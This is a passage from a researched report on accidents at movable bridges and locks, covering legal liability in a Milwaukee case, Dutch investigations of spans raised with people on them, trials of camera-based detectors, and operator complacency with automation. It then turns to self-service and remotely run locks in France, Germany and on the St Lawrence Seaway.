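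Timing is a more serious obstacle. Section 893.89 of the Wisconsin Statutes bars claims over the design or construction of an improvement to real property more than seven years after its substantial completion, down from ten years previously. Contractors finished the Kilbourn Avenue work in about 2008, so either limit ran out years before Dujardin walked onto the bridge. His family never had a chance to sue in time, but the state's supreme court has held that the statute is constitutional.

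The family has a few ways to avoid the time limit:

- It does not protect anyone who concealed or misrepresented a defect. The complaint accuses all four companies of doing so, but without details of who hid what from whom.
- It does not cover an owner's negligence in maintaining, operating or inspecting the improvement. This keeps part of the case against the city alive.
- The cameras may not count as an improvement to real property. When the supreme court decided that a school's football bleachers did count, it asked whether they could easily come apart and move. A camera on a pole can, although the defendants would say that the improvement was the renovated bridge as a whole.
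- Claims against the manufacturer of a defective material survive, but the family has not sued a camera maker.

The time limit may likewise bar only part of the safe-place claim. In a 2006 case about a ski resort, the supreme court held that the limit bars safe-place claims over structural defects but not over unsafe conditions associated with a structure. The family's best-supported allegation, about the position of the cameras, is probably out of time because it concerns design. Freezing and lag that the city left unrepaired look more like an unsafe condition.

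Wisconsin's rule for dividing damages adds to the problem. A defendant with less than 51% of the fault normally pays only its own share. If a jury set damages at $2 million and put 60% of the fault on the city and its operator and 20% on each engineering firm, the firms would owe $400,000 each. The cap would limit the city's payment to about $100,000, so the family would collect about $900,000 in total. This is probably why the lawyers allege that the companies and the city engaged in "concerted action". Defendants who act in concert can each owe the whole amount, and two engineering firms with insurance could pay it.

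By early December 2026 there was no public report of a ruling, a dismissal or a settlement in the case.

### If software had been watching

Suppose Milwaukee had replaced the operator in 2021 with a learned detector, software trained on example images to recognise people and vehicles, using the same cameras on the same poles. When a vessel requested an opening, the system would close the gates and raise the span if the detector found nobody on the deck. Suppose also that on 15 August 2022 the detector missed a man in a dark suit on the dark green bridge.

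Without a human operator, the family would have no claims against him, and could not argue that the city must pay for his mistake as his employer. They would lose little money, because the operator was under the same $50,000 limit as the city. They would also lose a witness, and the most useful evidence in the complaint is the operator's own account of what he could not see. A detector's log could be better evidence, but only if the city keeps it along with the pictures, and Milwaukee kept no pictures in 2022.

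The city might even be harder to sue. An operator who skips a required check has breached a ministerial duty, but when software fails, the human decisions behind the failure are which system to buy, how to test it and how cautious to make it. A city will describe all of these as policy choices. The family could reply that setting a detection threshold is a technical judgement rather than a governmental one. A Wisconsin appeals court drew that distinction in 1991, but courts have mostly applied it to medical decisions.

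Several claims would change little. The cameras would still be half a block away, and the city would still have to maintain them and answer to the Coast Guard for the bridge's operation. The safe-place claim would probably become stronger, since a detector is more plainly a "safety device" than an employee is. It would also be easier to show that the city had notice, because any earlier misses or near misses in the log would make it hard for the city to claim it had no opportunity to discover the problem. The engineers and contractors from 2008 could still rely on the time limit, and could now also blame the company that decided their cameras were good enough for a detector.

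The claim against the detector's supplier grows the most. In the real case nobody has sued a manufacturer, and a manufacturer could easily have defended itself by pointing to an operator's failure to look. Without an operator, the detector's failure to spot the person is the direct cause of the death. The supplier has no damages cap, and a 2021 installation is well within the seven-year limit. If the jury in the earlier example put 60% of the fault on the supplier, the supplier could owe the entire $2 million.

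The supplier would also find it harder to claim contractor immunity. A city can tell a contractor exactly where to put a camera, but it can't specify how a learned detector tells a man from a shadow, because the software gets this from its training data. The city could instead specify a result, such as no more than one missed pedestrian in 10,000. A supplier that met the figure might then argue that it had followed a reasonably precise specification and that Dujardin was the one pedestrian in 10,000 it was allowed to miss. Courts do not seem to have decided a case like this.

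The family would still have to prove that the product was defective, and a single miss does not prove it, because no detector catches everyone. Wisconsin's product liability statute requires a plaintiff who challenges a design to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. One possible alternative is a thermal camera, which detects body heat regardless of the colour of a suit. The family's experts would need to test the detector on dark clothing against a dark deck, ideally using the version that was running that day. The family might also show that the supplier knew about the weakness and gave no warning. The supplier would dispute whether software is a product, an argument that new European rules exclude. It would also blame the city for connecting the detector to poor cameras.

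Legislators could take away much of this claim. The Wisconsin Legislature's *An Act to create 86.52 of the statutes* (2025), a bill introduced in April 2025, would have protected makers, sellers, installers and owners of traffic control devices from liability if the devices complied with the state's manual. It failed in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). A similar law that covered bridge detectors would leave a family like the Dujardins with little beyond the capped claim against the city.

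On these assumptions, automation moves liability from a public body with a low cap towards a private supplier without one. That would probably help the victim's family, if it can afford the experts. The shift also gives suppliers a reason to insist that the city either keep a person at the console or agree by contract to cover their losses.

Owners that keep their operators could also face new claims. After the death, Milwaukee's public works department considered warning signs, larger monitors and better cameras, according to WTMJ (2022), and told the committee that it might add motion-sensing cameras later. Wisconsin transportation officials had tried motion sensors for pedestrians and given up on them, so in 2022 a city could reasonably say the technology was not ready. That defence weakens as detectors improve. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges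 lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them at the time. A family whose relative dies on a bridge with an operator but no detector could make the same argument.

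## Dutch bridge accidents from Zaandam to Gouda

Unlike in Milwaukee, camera images survive from three Dutch accidents in which an operator raised a span with someone on it. They happened at the Den Uylbrug in February 2015, the Prins Bernhardbrug in November 2018, and the Julianasluis, a lock with road bridges in Gouda, in January 2026. Two people died and two were badly hurt. In the first two accidents, the operator missed people visible on the screens. Investigators think the operator at Gouda probably missed a car.

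### Two accidents in Zaandam

The first two bridges are in Zaandam, north-west of Amsterdam. The municipality, Zaanstad, has run most of its larger bridges from a control centre since 2006.

On 6 February 2015 a woman cycled past flashing red lights on the Den Uylbrug and waited at a closed barrier. She thought she was safe, but she was standing on the movable span, and she seems to have mistaken a joint in the road surface for a stop line. The operator raised the span, and she fell to her death. *Object Detection As A Safety Check For Human Factors* (2020), a master's thesis by de Groot at Delft University of Technology, notes that the accident happened in broad daylight and that at least one camera had shown her for over a minute.

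The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame or liability, looked mainly at the municipality of Zaanstad. *Safety risks with moveable bridges*, an English summary of its investigation, criticises Zaanstad for treating a bridge as safe if each of its components met the applicable standards. Zaanstad gave its operators too little guidance on recognising danger, so safety "became the bridge operator's problem".

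Zaanstad then required operators of the Den Uylbrug to take an extra step before opening the span, made the bells louder, and gave the span yellow markings and an alarm button for passers-by. The only improvement that reached the other bridges was an extra screen at each desk, with four views of cyclists and pedestrians.

The next victims were visible on that extra screen. The board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) reconstructed their accident in *Veiligheid van op afstand bediende bruggen* (2019). On the rainy evening of 28 November 2018, an elderly couple on their daily walk climbed the stairs to the Prins Bernhardbrug, sharing an umbrella. They could see no vessel coming. The bridge gave pedestrians no advance warning, its red lights hung high enough for an umbrella to hide them, and the span looked the same as the rest of the path. When the couple heard a bell, they stopped in the middle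 of the span, and the barriers closed on either side of them. They had been on camera for 61 seconds when the operator gave the command to open, according to the control system's log, though elsewhere the board gives the time as a minute and a half.

The operator was experienced and fully trained. He had taken over at short notice because the colleague responsible for the bridge had gone to the toilet. The operator at the Den Uylbrug had been covering for a colleague for the same reason. An empty barge had just passed a railway bridge 550 metres away and would arrive in about three and a half minutes. To avoid slowing the barge, he cut the advance warning for road traffic from 40 seconds to four. The board thought the couple would probably have been off the span in time if he had let the full warning run.

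Shortening the warning was normal practice. Operators did it in 1,930 of the bridge's 2,593 openings (74%) between January 2018 and February 2019. In those openings the control system accepted the command to raise the span after 47 seconds at the earliest, and by the board's count operators gave the command within about five seconds of that moment 90% of the time. The board concluded that they were watching the control screen for the command to become available when they should have been looking at the bridge.

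Once the span was moving, the operator saw a "shadow" that he thought might be a person. He stopped the span 50 seconds after it started to rise, using the ordinary stop because the emergency stop would have jolted it. He did not lower it because he assumed, from his own experience on the water, that the barge could no longer stop. He did not radio the skipper to ask. After the barge passed, he kept the span up because he was afraid of crushing someone. Bystanders had crawled under the barriers to help, and the cameras no longer showed him the whole span.

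The couple clung to the railing for 1 minute 45 seconds after the span stopped, and fell 37 seconds after the barge had cleared the bridge. The man fell into the water. Passers-by rescued him, and he had to be resuscitated. His wife landed on the roadway and was badly injured.

### Seventy-two shortcomings and no binding standard

After the first accident, Zaanstad had promised to examine its bridges as whole systems, including the people who operate and use them. It developed a safety scan, tried it on four bridges and found 72 shortcomings that occurred on nearly all of its bridges. These included camera positions, how the screens presented the images, and the colour of the road surface. Zaanstad decided to scan every bridge before fixing the shared shortcomings. When the board reported in 2019, the municipality had still not made the improvements, which it expected to cost about €1.2 million.

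The Prins Bernhardbrug was not among the four. It dated from 2006 and met the design standard of the time, so the team gave it low priority and planned to scan it in January 2019, which turned out to be two months after the accident. Zaanstad told the board that its procedures were sufficient to prevent an accident. The board replied that this assumed operators would never make a mistake, which was unrealistic.

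The board also found that no binding standard covered remote operation of bridges outside Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency for main roads and waterways. Rijkswaterstaat's detailed requirements for camera views, screens and operating steps applied only to its own bridges. Municipalities and provinces had an outdated design standard with no requirements for cameras. They also had voluntary advice, such as Platform WOW's *Human Factors Bedientaak*, a guide to the operator's task that road and waterway managers drew up after the Den Uylbrug accident.

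When the board asked for better standards in 2016, the infrastructure minister replied that she had no power to impose rules on local governments. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *OVV rapport 'Veiligheid van op afstand bediende bruggen'* (2020), a letter to the board, a later minister promised to develop a shared national standard with the other bridge owners. She said she would consider making it law if they were not applying it widely enough after a year.

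CROW, a Dutch organisation that writes guidelines for roads and public works, didn't finish the shared standard, drawn up with large waterway managers, until 2024. It covered only bridges until CROW added locks in January 2026, according to *Onderzoek incident Julianasluis* (2026), a decision record from the provincial government of South Holland. The guideline covers how operators work, what they must be able to see and how owners should train them. Owners are supposed to start from it when they build or renovate, but they don't have to change existing bridges immediately.

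### Gouda, 21 January 2026

The Julianasluis has two lock chambers side by side, with bridges across both ends. Drivers crossing at either end go over two movable spans with a fixed section between them. The operators work in a building on the site, but they can't see the bridges well enough from there, so they rely entirely on cameras, as remote operators do.

Drivers can normally take the northern or southern route, whichever is open. On the day of the accident, the northern route was closed for maintenance, so all traffic had to use the southern one. The province, which owns the complex, hired the consultancy Intergo to investigate. The times below are from Intergo's *Ongevalsonderzoek Julianasluis* (2026).

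| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:13:32 | The red lights come on as the car approaches from the east |
| 09:13:34 | The car passes the lights and drives onto the bridge |
| 09:13:38 | The western entry barrier closes; the car in front has got past the open exit barrier but stops just beyond it in a queue |
| 09:13:44 | The car stops on the fixed section between the two spans |
| 09:13:45 | The eastern entry barrier closes behind it |
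| 09:13:55 to 09:14:00 | Both exit barriers close, with the car between them |
| 09:14:02 | The barriers for cyclists close |
| 09:14:16 | The car starts to reverse |
| 09:14:28 | It stops with its rear wheels on a movable span |
| 09:14:30 | The span starts to rise |
| 09:14:37 to 09:14:41 | The span lifts the back of the car, which tips over onto its roof and rolls towards the opening |
| 09:14:42 | The car falls into the water |
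| 09:14:46 | The span stops |
| 09:15:29 | The car is completely under water |

The driver was alone in the car and died. Nobody can now say why the car reversed. Intergo considered the movable spans hard to tell apart from the fixed road, so the driver may not have realised where the danger was.

A similar accident had happened in September 2007 at the Ketelbrug, a motorway bridge, when a 64-year-old woman drove under the first barrier and found the second one closed. She reversed, fell with her car through the gap between the opening parts of the bridge, and drowned. The operator said he had not noticed a vehicle between the barriers.

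### Five barriers, three of them one person

Intergo analysed the accident as the failure of five safety barriers, meaning measures that should have prevented it or limited the harm.

1. Red lights and entry barriers stop traffic before the bridge. The car passed the lights two seconds after they came on, and these lights have no yellow phase.
2. The operator closes the exit barriers only after checking that the area is empty. They closed with the car inside.
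3. Yellow lines on the movable spans tell drivers not to stop there. The car reversed onto a span and stopped.
4. The operator checks again before raising the span. It started to rise two seconds after the car had stopped on it.
5. The operator halts the span if something goes wrong. It came to rest 16 seconds after it had started, when the car was already in the water.

The second, fourth and fifth barriers all depend on one person noticing something on the same set of screens. An operator who misunderstands the situation on the bridge will probably fail at all three, so they offer less protection than three independent barriers would. Intergo pointed out that the same is true of most structures that people operate by camera.

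At the southern end, an operator has to look at four images to see the whole closed-off area. The car appeared on only two of them. The other two are mainly for watching the barriers. They show much of both bridge decks, but not the fixed section in the middle or part of the movable spans, so an operator who sees no traffic on them can easily conclude that the area is empty. The car had stopped on the fixed section. If the driver had pulled right up to the exit barrier, as people in a queue usually do, the car would have been visible on these two images as well.

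The gap originated in a 2014 camera plan. Its designers considered only one of the two locks and treated the bridges as if operators closed them off separately, although in practice they always close off both together. A camera at the northern end shows both decks in one image, but the southern end has no such camera. The training documents also had no instructions on which images to check at each step. New operators learned on the job from experienced colleagues for about three weeks and seldom practised emergencies.

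Intergo suggested that the operator may have looked only at the two barrier images, or may have looked at all four and overlooked the car because he didn't expect one there. It called both explanations speculative.

Intergo found that the Julianasluis control room, desks and control panel mostly met the CROW guideline, but that the camera views, training and operators' working methods fell short. Operators said in interviews that they sometimes moved a bridge and a lock gate at the same time to let vessels through faster, which the guideline rules out because each movement needs their full attention. Intergo did not say that this happened on 21 January, and it warned that a departure from the guideline is not necessarily a cause of the accident.

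An earlier accident had happened at this lock in July 2018. A cyclist stopped at a white line in front of a barrier, believing he was in the right place, but he was on the span. He fell several metres and was badly injured. The province then improved the cameras and, on its consultants' advice, removed signs and markings to make the road less confusing. Intergo now recommends making the movable spans stand out more. The province considers the two pieces of advice contradictory and plans to choose between them in early 2027.

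Binding rules might not have been enough to prevent the accident. Rijkswaterstaat had its own mandatory standard in 2025, when a bridge at its Prinses Margrietsluis in Lemmer opened with someone on the deck. The operators there had no fixed routine for checking the cameras either.

### An investigation without the operator

The police began a criminal investigation straight after the Gouda accident and treated the operator as a suspect, so Intergo did not approach him. Intergo inferred that he overlooked the car, mainly by assuming that he would not have closed the barriers if he had seen it. His account could confirm this or point to another explanation, for example that the image froze or that he saw the car but expected it to drive off. Intergo could not establish whether he had pressed the emergency stop or the ordinary one.

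As of 7 July 2026 prosecutors had not decided what to do next. Provincie Zuid-Holland had expected them to finish soon, but the prosecutors would no longer give a date. The province published Intergo's findings without waiting for them, although it recognised that the report might become part of the criminal case, where others might interpret its assumptions differently. Intergo can revise the report once the criminal investigation is over.

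So the threat of punishment harms safety, because the person who knows most about the accident has a good reason to say nothing while other operators continue to work with similar screens. The Safety Board might have been a more independent investigator, but after a preliminary look it decided in March 2026 not to hold a full inquiry. That left the investigation to Intergo, a consultancy working for the bridge's owner, and the owner expects the driver's relatives to hold it liable. Intergo was nonetheless quite critical of its client.

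Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Plan van aanpak n.a.v. ongevalsonderzoek Julianasluis*, the action plan that followed, starts with the cameras and training. The province is checking a new camera plan against Intergo's findings as part of maintenance that was due to run from October 2026 to April 2027. Operators will get a card showing which images to look at, and a simulator should be fully in use by the end of 2027. The province will also lower the speed limit on one approach during the work and warn drivers earlier.

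It is more hesitant about simultaneous operation. It agrees that operators should not do two critical things at once, but to keep traffic moving, it is studying whether they can start one process during a pause in another.

### What a detector would have to do

Intergo's most important recommendation is a technical barrier that detects vehicles and people in the closed-off area. It should supplement the operator rather than replace them, so that both check the bridge. The Safety Board had made much the same point about Zaandam, where neither bridge had a system to stop the span from opening while someone was on it.

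The three accidents make a fairly strong case for using software to monitor the camera images. Cameras had captured the victims or their vehicle each time, so the difficulty was getting someone to notice them. Software can examine all four images at Gouda continuously, without relying on the assumption that cars always close up behind the one in front. It would help less where the cameras themselves are the problem, as the family's lawyers say they were in Milwaukee.

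The car got onto the movable span sometime between 09:14:16 and 09:14:28, so such a detector would have had between two and 14 seconds before the span began to move if it watched only the span. One that watched the whole area between the barriers would have had 30 seconds from the time the exit barriers closed. Better still, it could have kept those barriers open so that the driver could leave when the queue moved.

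The detector also has to work before the span moves. At the Prins Bernhardbrug the operator eventually suspected that someone was there, but by then a barge was approaching and he risked crushing somebody, so he had no safe choice. This is another reason to prefer an interlock, as Moses and Costa do, to a warning that the operator may notice too late or override. Intergo's recommendation does not specify which of the two to use.

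An interlock makes false alarms more disruptive because each one holds up a vessel until somebody deals with it. The Prins Bernhardbrug opened about six times a day, so a false alarm in 1% of openings would mean one roughly every two weeks. Since people are rarely left on a span, most alarms might well be false, and operators who have overridden many false alarms will be quick to override the next alarm.

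The William Pontbrug in Zaanstad used to run automatically, but at the end of 2017 the municipality found that several sensors were not working reliably. It immediately put an operator back at the bridge and later decided to convert it to remote operation.

### Trials of learned detectors

De Groot worked with Zaanstad to find out whether a learned detector could do better. He trained a Mask R-CNN, a type of neural network that finds and outlines objects in an image, on images from the town's bridge cameras. This custom version found more of the people and vehicles in footage from three bridges than a version trained only on general images, which is a reason to train a detector on images from the kind of camera it will use. It also detected the couple in the footage of the Prins Bernhardbrug accident, but it could miss people who overlapped in the picture.

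De Groot called the results promising, which they were for a proof of concept. But finding two people in a recording of a known accident is much easier than finding everyone at every bridge opening for years, in rain and glare, without stopping the bridge unnecessarily. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2020, but regulators are only beginning to address whether one is reliable enough to control a bridge in their rules for AI in infrastructure.

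In March 2023 a man fell from another of Zaanstad's bridges, the Beatrixbrug, during an opening, and survived. *Rapport Intern Onderzoek Ongeval Beatrixbrug*, the municipality's internal investigation, records that Zaanstad had stopped a project to install alert buttons on its bridges. It had decided to add object detection to the cameras instead, after improving the camera positions, which it expected to finish by the end of 2023. This decision was questionable, because bystanders at the Prins Bernhardbrug saw the couple and tried to get the operator's attention, and a button would have given them a way to do so. Buttons and detectors also fail for different reasons, so there is a good case for having both.

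South Holland is moving more cautiously. Provincie Zuid-Holland planned to survey the available systems in the third quarter of 2026, then equip one bridge with each type it selects for operators to use during a boating season. The pilots should end by the third quarter of 2027. If the evaluation is positive and there is money, the province will start introducing detection in 2028, two years after the accident. The most useful results would be how many people the systems missed, how many false alarms they raised, and how often operators overrode them over the whole season.

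### Whether the operator keeps looking

Adding a detector helps only if the operator keeps checking the bridge. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator misses one in 1,000 people left on a span and a detector misses one in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in 100,000 cases. But if the operator stops looking because the detector is there, the two together will miss one in 100, ten times as many as the operator would alone.

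By the same figures, operators could become much less careful before the detector did more harm than good. An operator and detector together would miss as many people as the operator did alone if the operator began to miss one person in ten, a hundred times as many as before. The real margin is probably smaller, since the operator and the detector use the same cameras and would both be more likely to miss people in darkness or glare.

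Operators' vigilance is not high to begin with, because people often miss things that are rarely there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for objects missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. A bridge operator who has found the span empty hundreds of times in a row is in a similar position. This is a good argument for a detector, which doesn't get used to empty bridges, but also a reason to doubt that operators would keep searching carefully once one was installed.

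Research in other fields supports that doubt. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviewed studies of pilots and other users of automated aids and found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not prevent it. Users also tended to miss what an imperfect aid missed, even after training or instructions. A Gouda operator who is moving a lock gate and a bridge at the same time has to divide their attention in the same way.

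The best evidence from bridges is more encouraging. Stuut, van Doorn and de Jong (2019), in *The Use of Automatic Object Detection Signals from Smart Cameras*, tested how simulated detection signals affected how operators ran Rijkswaterstaat bridges. The signals were reliable but incomplete, as a real detector's would be. Operators performed better with the signals, and eye tracking showed that the signals drew their attention effectively. They also kept searching for road users without waiting for a signal, although they did not feel more aware of the situation.

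This is direct evidence against the fear that operators would immediately stop looking. However, participants in an experiment know they are being watched, and they haven't had time to learn that the system is nearly always right. Over-reliance could take months to develop. The province's pilots could test for it by tracking operators' eye movements at the start and end of the season, or by occasionally showing operators a recorded pedestrian in a simulator without the signal.

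The detector's design can also reduce how much the operator relies on it. If it displays "bridge clear", the operator may skip the check. The operator has less reason to rely on a detector that stays silent until they have confirmed that the bridge is empty, and then blocks the span from opening if it detects anyone still on it. The owner would also have to avoid using the added safety to open the bridge faster. Zaanstad's operators turned an optional shortcut into the normal way of opening a bridge, and a detector could easily become a reason to shorten the remaining checks.

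### Blame and the nearest human

If an operator and a detector both miss someone, the operator may well take most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in complex automated systems a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, despite having had only limited control over the system, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on the errors of operators and pilots who had been working with confusing automated systems.

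Parts of the Gouda case fit Elish's argument well. The operator is the only suspect the province mentions, but he did not draw up the camera plan, decide the content of the training or close the northern route. The Safety Board made a similar point three years before Elish, when it remarked that safety had become the operator's problem at the Den Uylbrug.

There are also good objections. Elish was mainly concerned with people who share control with automation, whereas the Dutch operators made the decisive choice themselves, since none of these spans rose until a person gave the command. At the Prins Bernhardbrug, nothing in the system stopped the operator from letting the full warning run and taking longer to look. An operator who could never be held responsible might have less reason to take that time. The operators also did not receive all the blame. The Safety Board directed most of its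 criticism at Zaanstad, and the province expects to receive any claim for damages. Being a suspect also does not mean being charged or convicted.

These objections are somewhat weaker once a detector is in place, because a human and a machine then share control. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described crashes of cars under such shared control and studied how people assigned blame. When only one of the two had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less.

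Judges and prosecutors have more information than survey participants and may reason differently. Still, an operator whose detector missed a pedestrian would be in a difficult position. Prosecutors could say that the operator's job was to catch that kind of error, while the defence would point to research showing that people are poor at it. Stored images and a detector log would help settle the dispute. It would also help if the owner had decided in advance, in writing, how much it expects the operator to catch when the detector reports nothing.

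## Locks that boaters set in motion, and locks run from a distance

At many small locks in France and Germany, boaters start the machinery themselves by turning a lever or pressing a button, and fixed logic runs the rest of the sequence. These boaters are not employees and may have hired their boats that morning. Large commercial locks can run the same sequence automatically, but an operator is usually still in charge, either beside the chamber or in a control centre.

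### Why small locks lost their keepers

According to Germany's federal waterways authority, WSV, a hand-operated lock often needed three workers: an assistant at each gate or side, and a lock master who gave the orders. Electric motors and a central control post later allowed one person to run the lock. From the early 1990s, programmable controllers could run the whole cycle, so the remaining keeper mainly kept watch and talked to crews.

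Whether that job is worth a salary depends on traffic. A leisure lock can stand idle for hours, and many close for the winter. On the Finow Canal, north-east of Berlin, one employee covered two locks, and WSV's guide for boaters, *Wassersport auf Bundeswasserstraßen zwischen Elbe und Oder*, warned of delays as a result. Holidaymakers also have time to work a lock themselves, and some enjoy it. In its *IWA policy statement on the operability of locks and moveable bridges*, the Inland Waterways Association prefers user operation on British waterways for both reasons, but supports keepers at tidal locks and wherever somebody has to supervise traffic.

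Commercial locks spread the cost of a keeper over more traffic, and their keepers do more than move gates. The Austrian waterway company viadonau has more than 50 people supervising its Danube locks around the clock in 12-hour shifts. They direct traffic, give orders to vessels and start proceedings against skippers who break the rules, so a self-service lever could replace only a small part of their job.

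Some small locks still have keepers. The *Guide du plaisancier* (2023), a boaters' guide to the waterways of central France and Burgundy, says that most locks on the canal beside the Loire are still worked by hand, with a keeper supervising. Its publisher, Voies navigables de France (VNF), the public body that runs most French waterways, was automating a few of them at the time.

### An automatic lock at Nargis

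Lock 5 at Nargis is on the Canal du Loing, south of Paris, where 18 of the 19 locks are automatic. Boaters work the locks with a remote control that they collect near either end of the canal. A red and a green light side by side mean the lock has accepted the request and is getting ready. When only green shows, the boater enters, takes the engine out of gear and moors. The gates at the far end open once the water levels match.

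On some other canals, the boater pulls or twists a pole hanging over the channel, then starts the cycle with a blue pole inside the chamber. A red emergency lever is next to the blue pole. BoatNews' *Understanding and using automatic locks on inland waterways* describes a third type, a push-button terminal on the bank, which sometimes requires a key to deter vandals.

No keeper is on duty at the automatic locks. An emergency stop button halts the movement and alerts a VNF employee, who then has to travel to the lock. Boaters on the river Seille may work the locks themselves, and in summer they can continue during the staff's lunch hour, but anyone who gets into difficulty then has to wait for the staff to return.

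VNF does not tell boaters what the sensors check, so a careful boater would assume that the lock won't detect someone in the water. The guide makes the person in charge of the boat responsible for life jackets, mooring and handling the lines. France's general police regulations for inland navigation forbid tying up to the safety ladders. The guide warns against knots in the mooring lines, because a boat that can't drop with the water can end up hanging from the wall.

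### A self-service lock at Kassel

The lock at Kassel, on the river Fulda, closed in 2016 after the federal government downgraded the waterway and inspectors found defects. *Neubau der Stadtschleuse Kassel* (Stadt Kassel, 2019) set out plans to replace the old chamber, which was 85 metres long and 10 wide, with one measuring 35 by 6.75 metres. The new lock opened without a keeper in June 2023. Fröhlich (2023), whose company supplied the controls, explained them in *Stadtschleuse Kassel*.

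A boater turns a green lever at the waiting place, and a text display confirms the request. The gate opens and a green light signals the boats to enter. Once everyone is inside with their lines in hand, the crew of the first boat turns a second green lever in the chamber. The gates close, the water rises or falls, and the far gate opens.

Four kinds of check protect this sequence:

- Three probes measure the water level at each point, and the controller goes by any two that agree. A gate can't open until the levels on both sides are equal.
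- A drive can move only while all the other gates and valves are closed.
- Scanners mounted five metres above the water look for objects in front of and behind each gate, and the gate moves only if they find none. They watch a zone 40 centimetres above the surface, so they would probably miss the head of a swimmer.
- Pressure strips on the gates react to a force of 70 newtons, about the weight of seven kilograms. The gate then brakes and briefly reverses.

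Fröhlich acknowledged that the scanners have no direct safety function, because the distance and area they cover are too large. The horizontal strips also can't protect every user, because they sit at the waterline and the level of the Fulda varies.

Boaters can also stop the lock with a lever. Control room staff at the city's water company can see the danger areas at the gates through movable cameras and speak to boaters by intercom or loudspeaker. They supervise less closely than a remote operator does, because they don't have to approve each cycle.

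A technical defect put the lock out of action in June 2025, two years after it opened, and WSA Weser's *Schifffahrtspolizeiliche Anordnung Nr. 28/2025* (2025) closed it until further notice. According to the notice, people could still carry boats around it. An owner can shut a leisure lock whenever the controls are in doubt, but it is much harder to shut a lock on a busy river or a bridge on a city street.

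### What German rules ask of the boater

Two sections of the German inland navigation regulations matter most here. Section 1.04 obliges everyone on the waterway to take the precautions that ordinary care requires, in particular to avoid endangering life or damaging boats and structures. Section 6.28 covers behaviour in locks and requires users to follow the operating instructions.

WSV's guide to the self-service locks between the Elbe and the Oder asks boaters to wait until every boat is in before starting the cycle. Whoever turns the lever must then stay within reach of the switches until the boat leaves, in case they need to press the red stop. The guide also recommends one person on the bow line and another on the stern line. A crew of two therefore has three jobs to do, unless the boat lies right beside the switches.

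The lock has a call post for reporting technical faults, and a monitoring centre in Parchim is responsible for about a dozen locks on one waterway. The person beside the lever can act faster than help can come through either.

That person may have very little experience, and can take on a keeper's safety role an hour after learning about it. Germany allows people without a boating licence to hire certain boats on selected waterways after a briefing. *Einweisung Charterbescheinigung* (2023), a briefing checklist from the boat hire company Kuhnle-Tours, covers lights, buoys, right of way and many other topics, including self-service locks "where necessary".

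### The St Lawrence Seaway

The St Lawrence Seaway, which has 15 locks and 19 movable bridges, moved its staff away from the structures without handing the controls to ships' crews. Fontaine and Swift, two engineers at the Canadian corporation that runs the Seaway with an American counterpart, trace the change to the early 2000s, when the Seaway needed to cut operating costs. It began by studying remote operation of eight of its largest bridges. These already had modern controls, and the traffic centres were already tracking ships.

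The remaining bridges and the locks followed about ten years later, so the "twenty years" of experience that Fontaine and Swift reported in 2022 was mostly with bridges. Experience with locks was perhaps half as long.

The machinery carries out the movements, while the operator decides when to start, judges from the cameras whether the area is clear, and takes account of wind and fog. Some of the design advice deals with mistakes that only a remote operator could make. At a desk that controls several structures, the operator should be able to switch between them only when nothing is moving. The cameras and the emergency stop should switch over at the same time, so that nobody stops the wrong bridge. A large sign, readable from three metres away, should show which structure the desk is controlling.

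Fontaine and Swift also list the elimination of "risk of errors" as an advantage. They give no accident figures from before or after the change, and the claim is hard to believe, since a remote operator can still overlook someone on a screen. The Seaway's long experience shows that remote operation is workable on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence that remote operation is safer.

### Germany's commercial locks

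Germany has been moving its commercial locks into control centres under a common standard. Before setting that standard, WSV had ergonomists examine 45 workstations in 15 existing centres over about 18 months. Their 2012 report concluded that one operator may handle at most two lock cycles at once, and must stagger critical steps such as opening and closing gates. It also recommended as few monitors as possible, because managers had often tried to make up for missing information by adding video.

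The automation therefore runs the sequence, but WSV has kept a person responsible for supervising it and dealing with ships. The limit on simultaneous cycles is more useful than a limit on the number of structures, such as the Coast Guard's rule of thumb of three bridges per operator, because two moving gates can take all of an operator's attention while ten idle locks take little. Operators at Gouda had been moving a bridge and a lock gate at the same time.

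The standard treats leisure locks differently. WSV expects boaters to operate these locks themselves and the control centre to help only when something goes wrong.

Lock keepers on the French side of the Rhine are worried about a project affecting their locks. Écluse Alerte's *Sauvons les éclusiers pour sauver le Rhin* ("save the lock keepers to save the Rhine") argues that the keepers' constant presence makes them the entry point for the emergency services. Its examples include a deckhand who cuts a finger because a rope was badly tied and an elderly cruise passenger with heart trouble. The campaign has an obvious interest in keeping the jobs, but its argument is a good one, because a remote operator can call an ambulance but can't meet it at the gate.

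### Accidents and responsibility

Public investigations of accidents at self-service locks seem to be scarce, as do published accident rates, so it is difficult to say whether removing the keepers has led to deaths. An injury to one boater may not prompt the kind of inquiry that follows a death on a city bridge.

The operator was on site for the Seaway's best-known accident involving a movable structure. In August 2001 a lift bridge at Allanburg, on the Welland Canal, came down on the grain ship *Windoc* as it passed underneath. The span tore away the wheelhouse and the ship caught fire. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had lowered the span before the ship was clear and that he had probably been impaired. The board does not assign legal liability, but an employer is generally liable for a mistake like this, and an investigator has no reason to blame the ship's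 crew for trusting a raised bridge.

Remote operation might have helped, because colleagues in a shared control room could have noticed that something was wrong with the operator. But he would also have been able to control several structures.

Other failures have little to do with who is watching the lock. The Rhône's large locks are run from a control centre. In February 2020, a major failure at one of them, Sablons, which has a drop of about 17 metres, wrecked the 15-metre-high downstream gate while the chamber was filling. The company that runs the lock would have been responsible for maintaining the gate whatever instructions it gave users.

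### What the boater takes over

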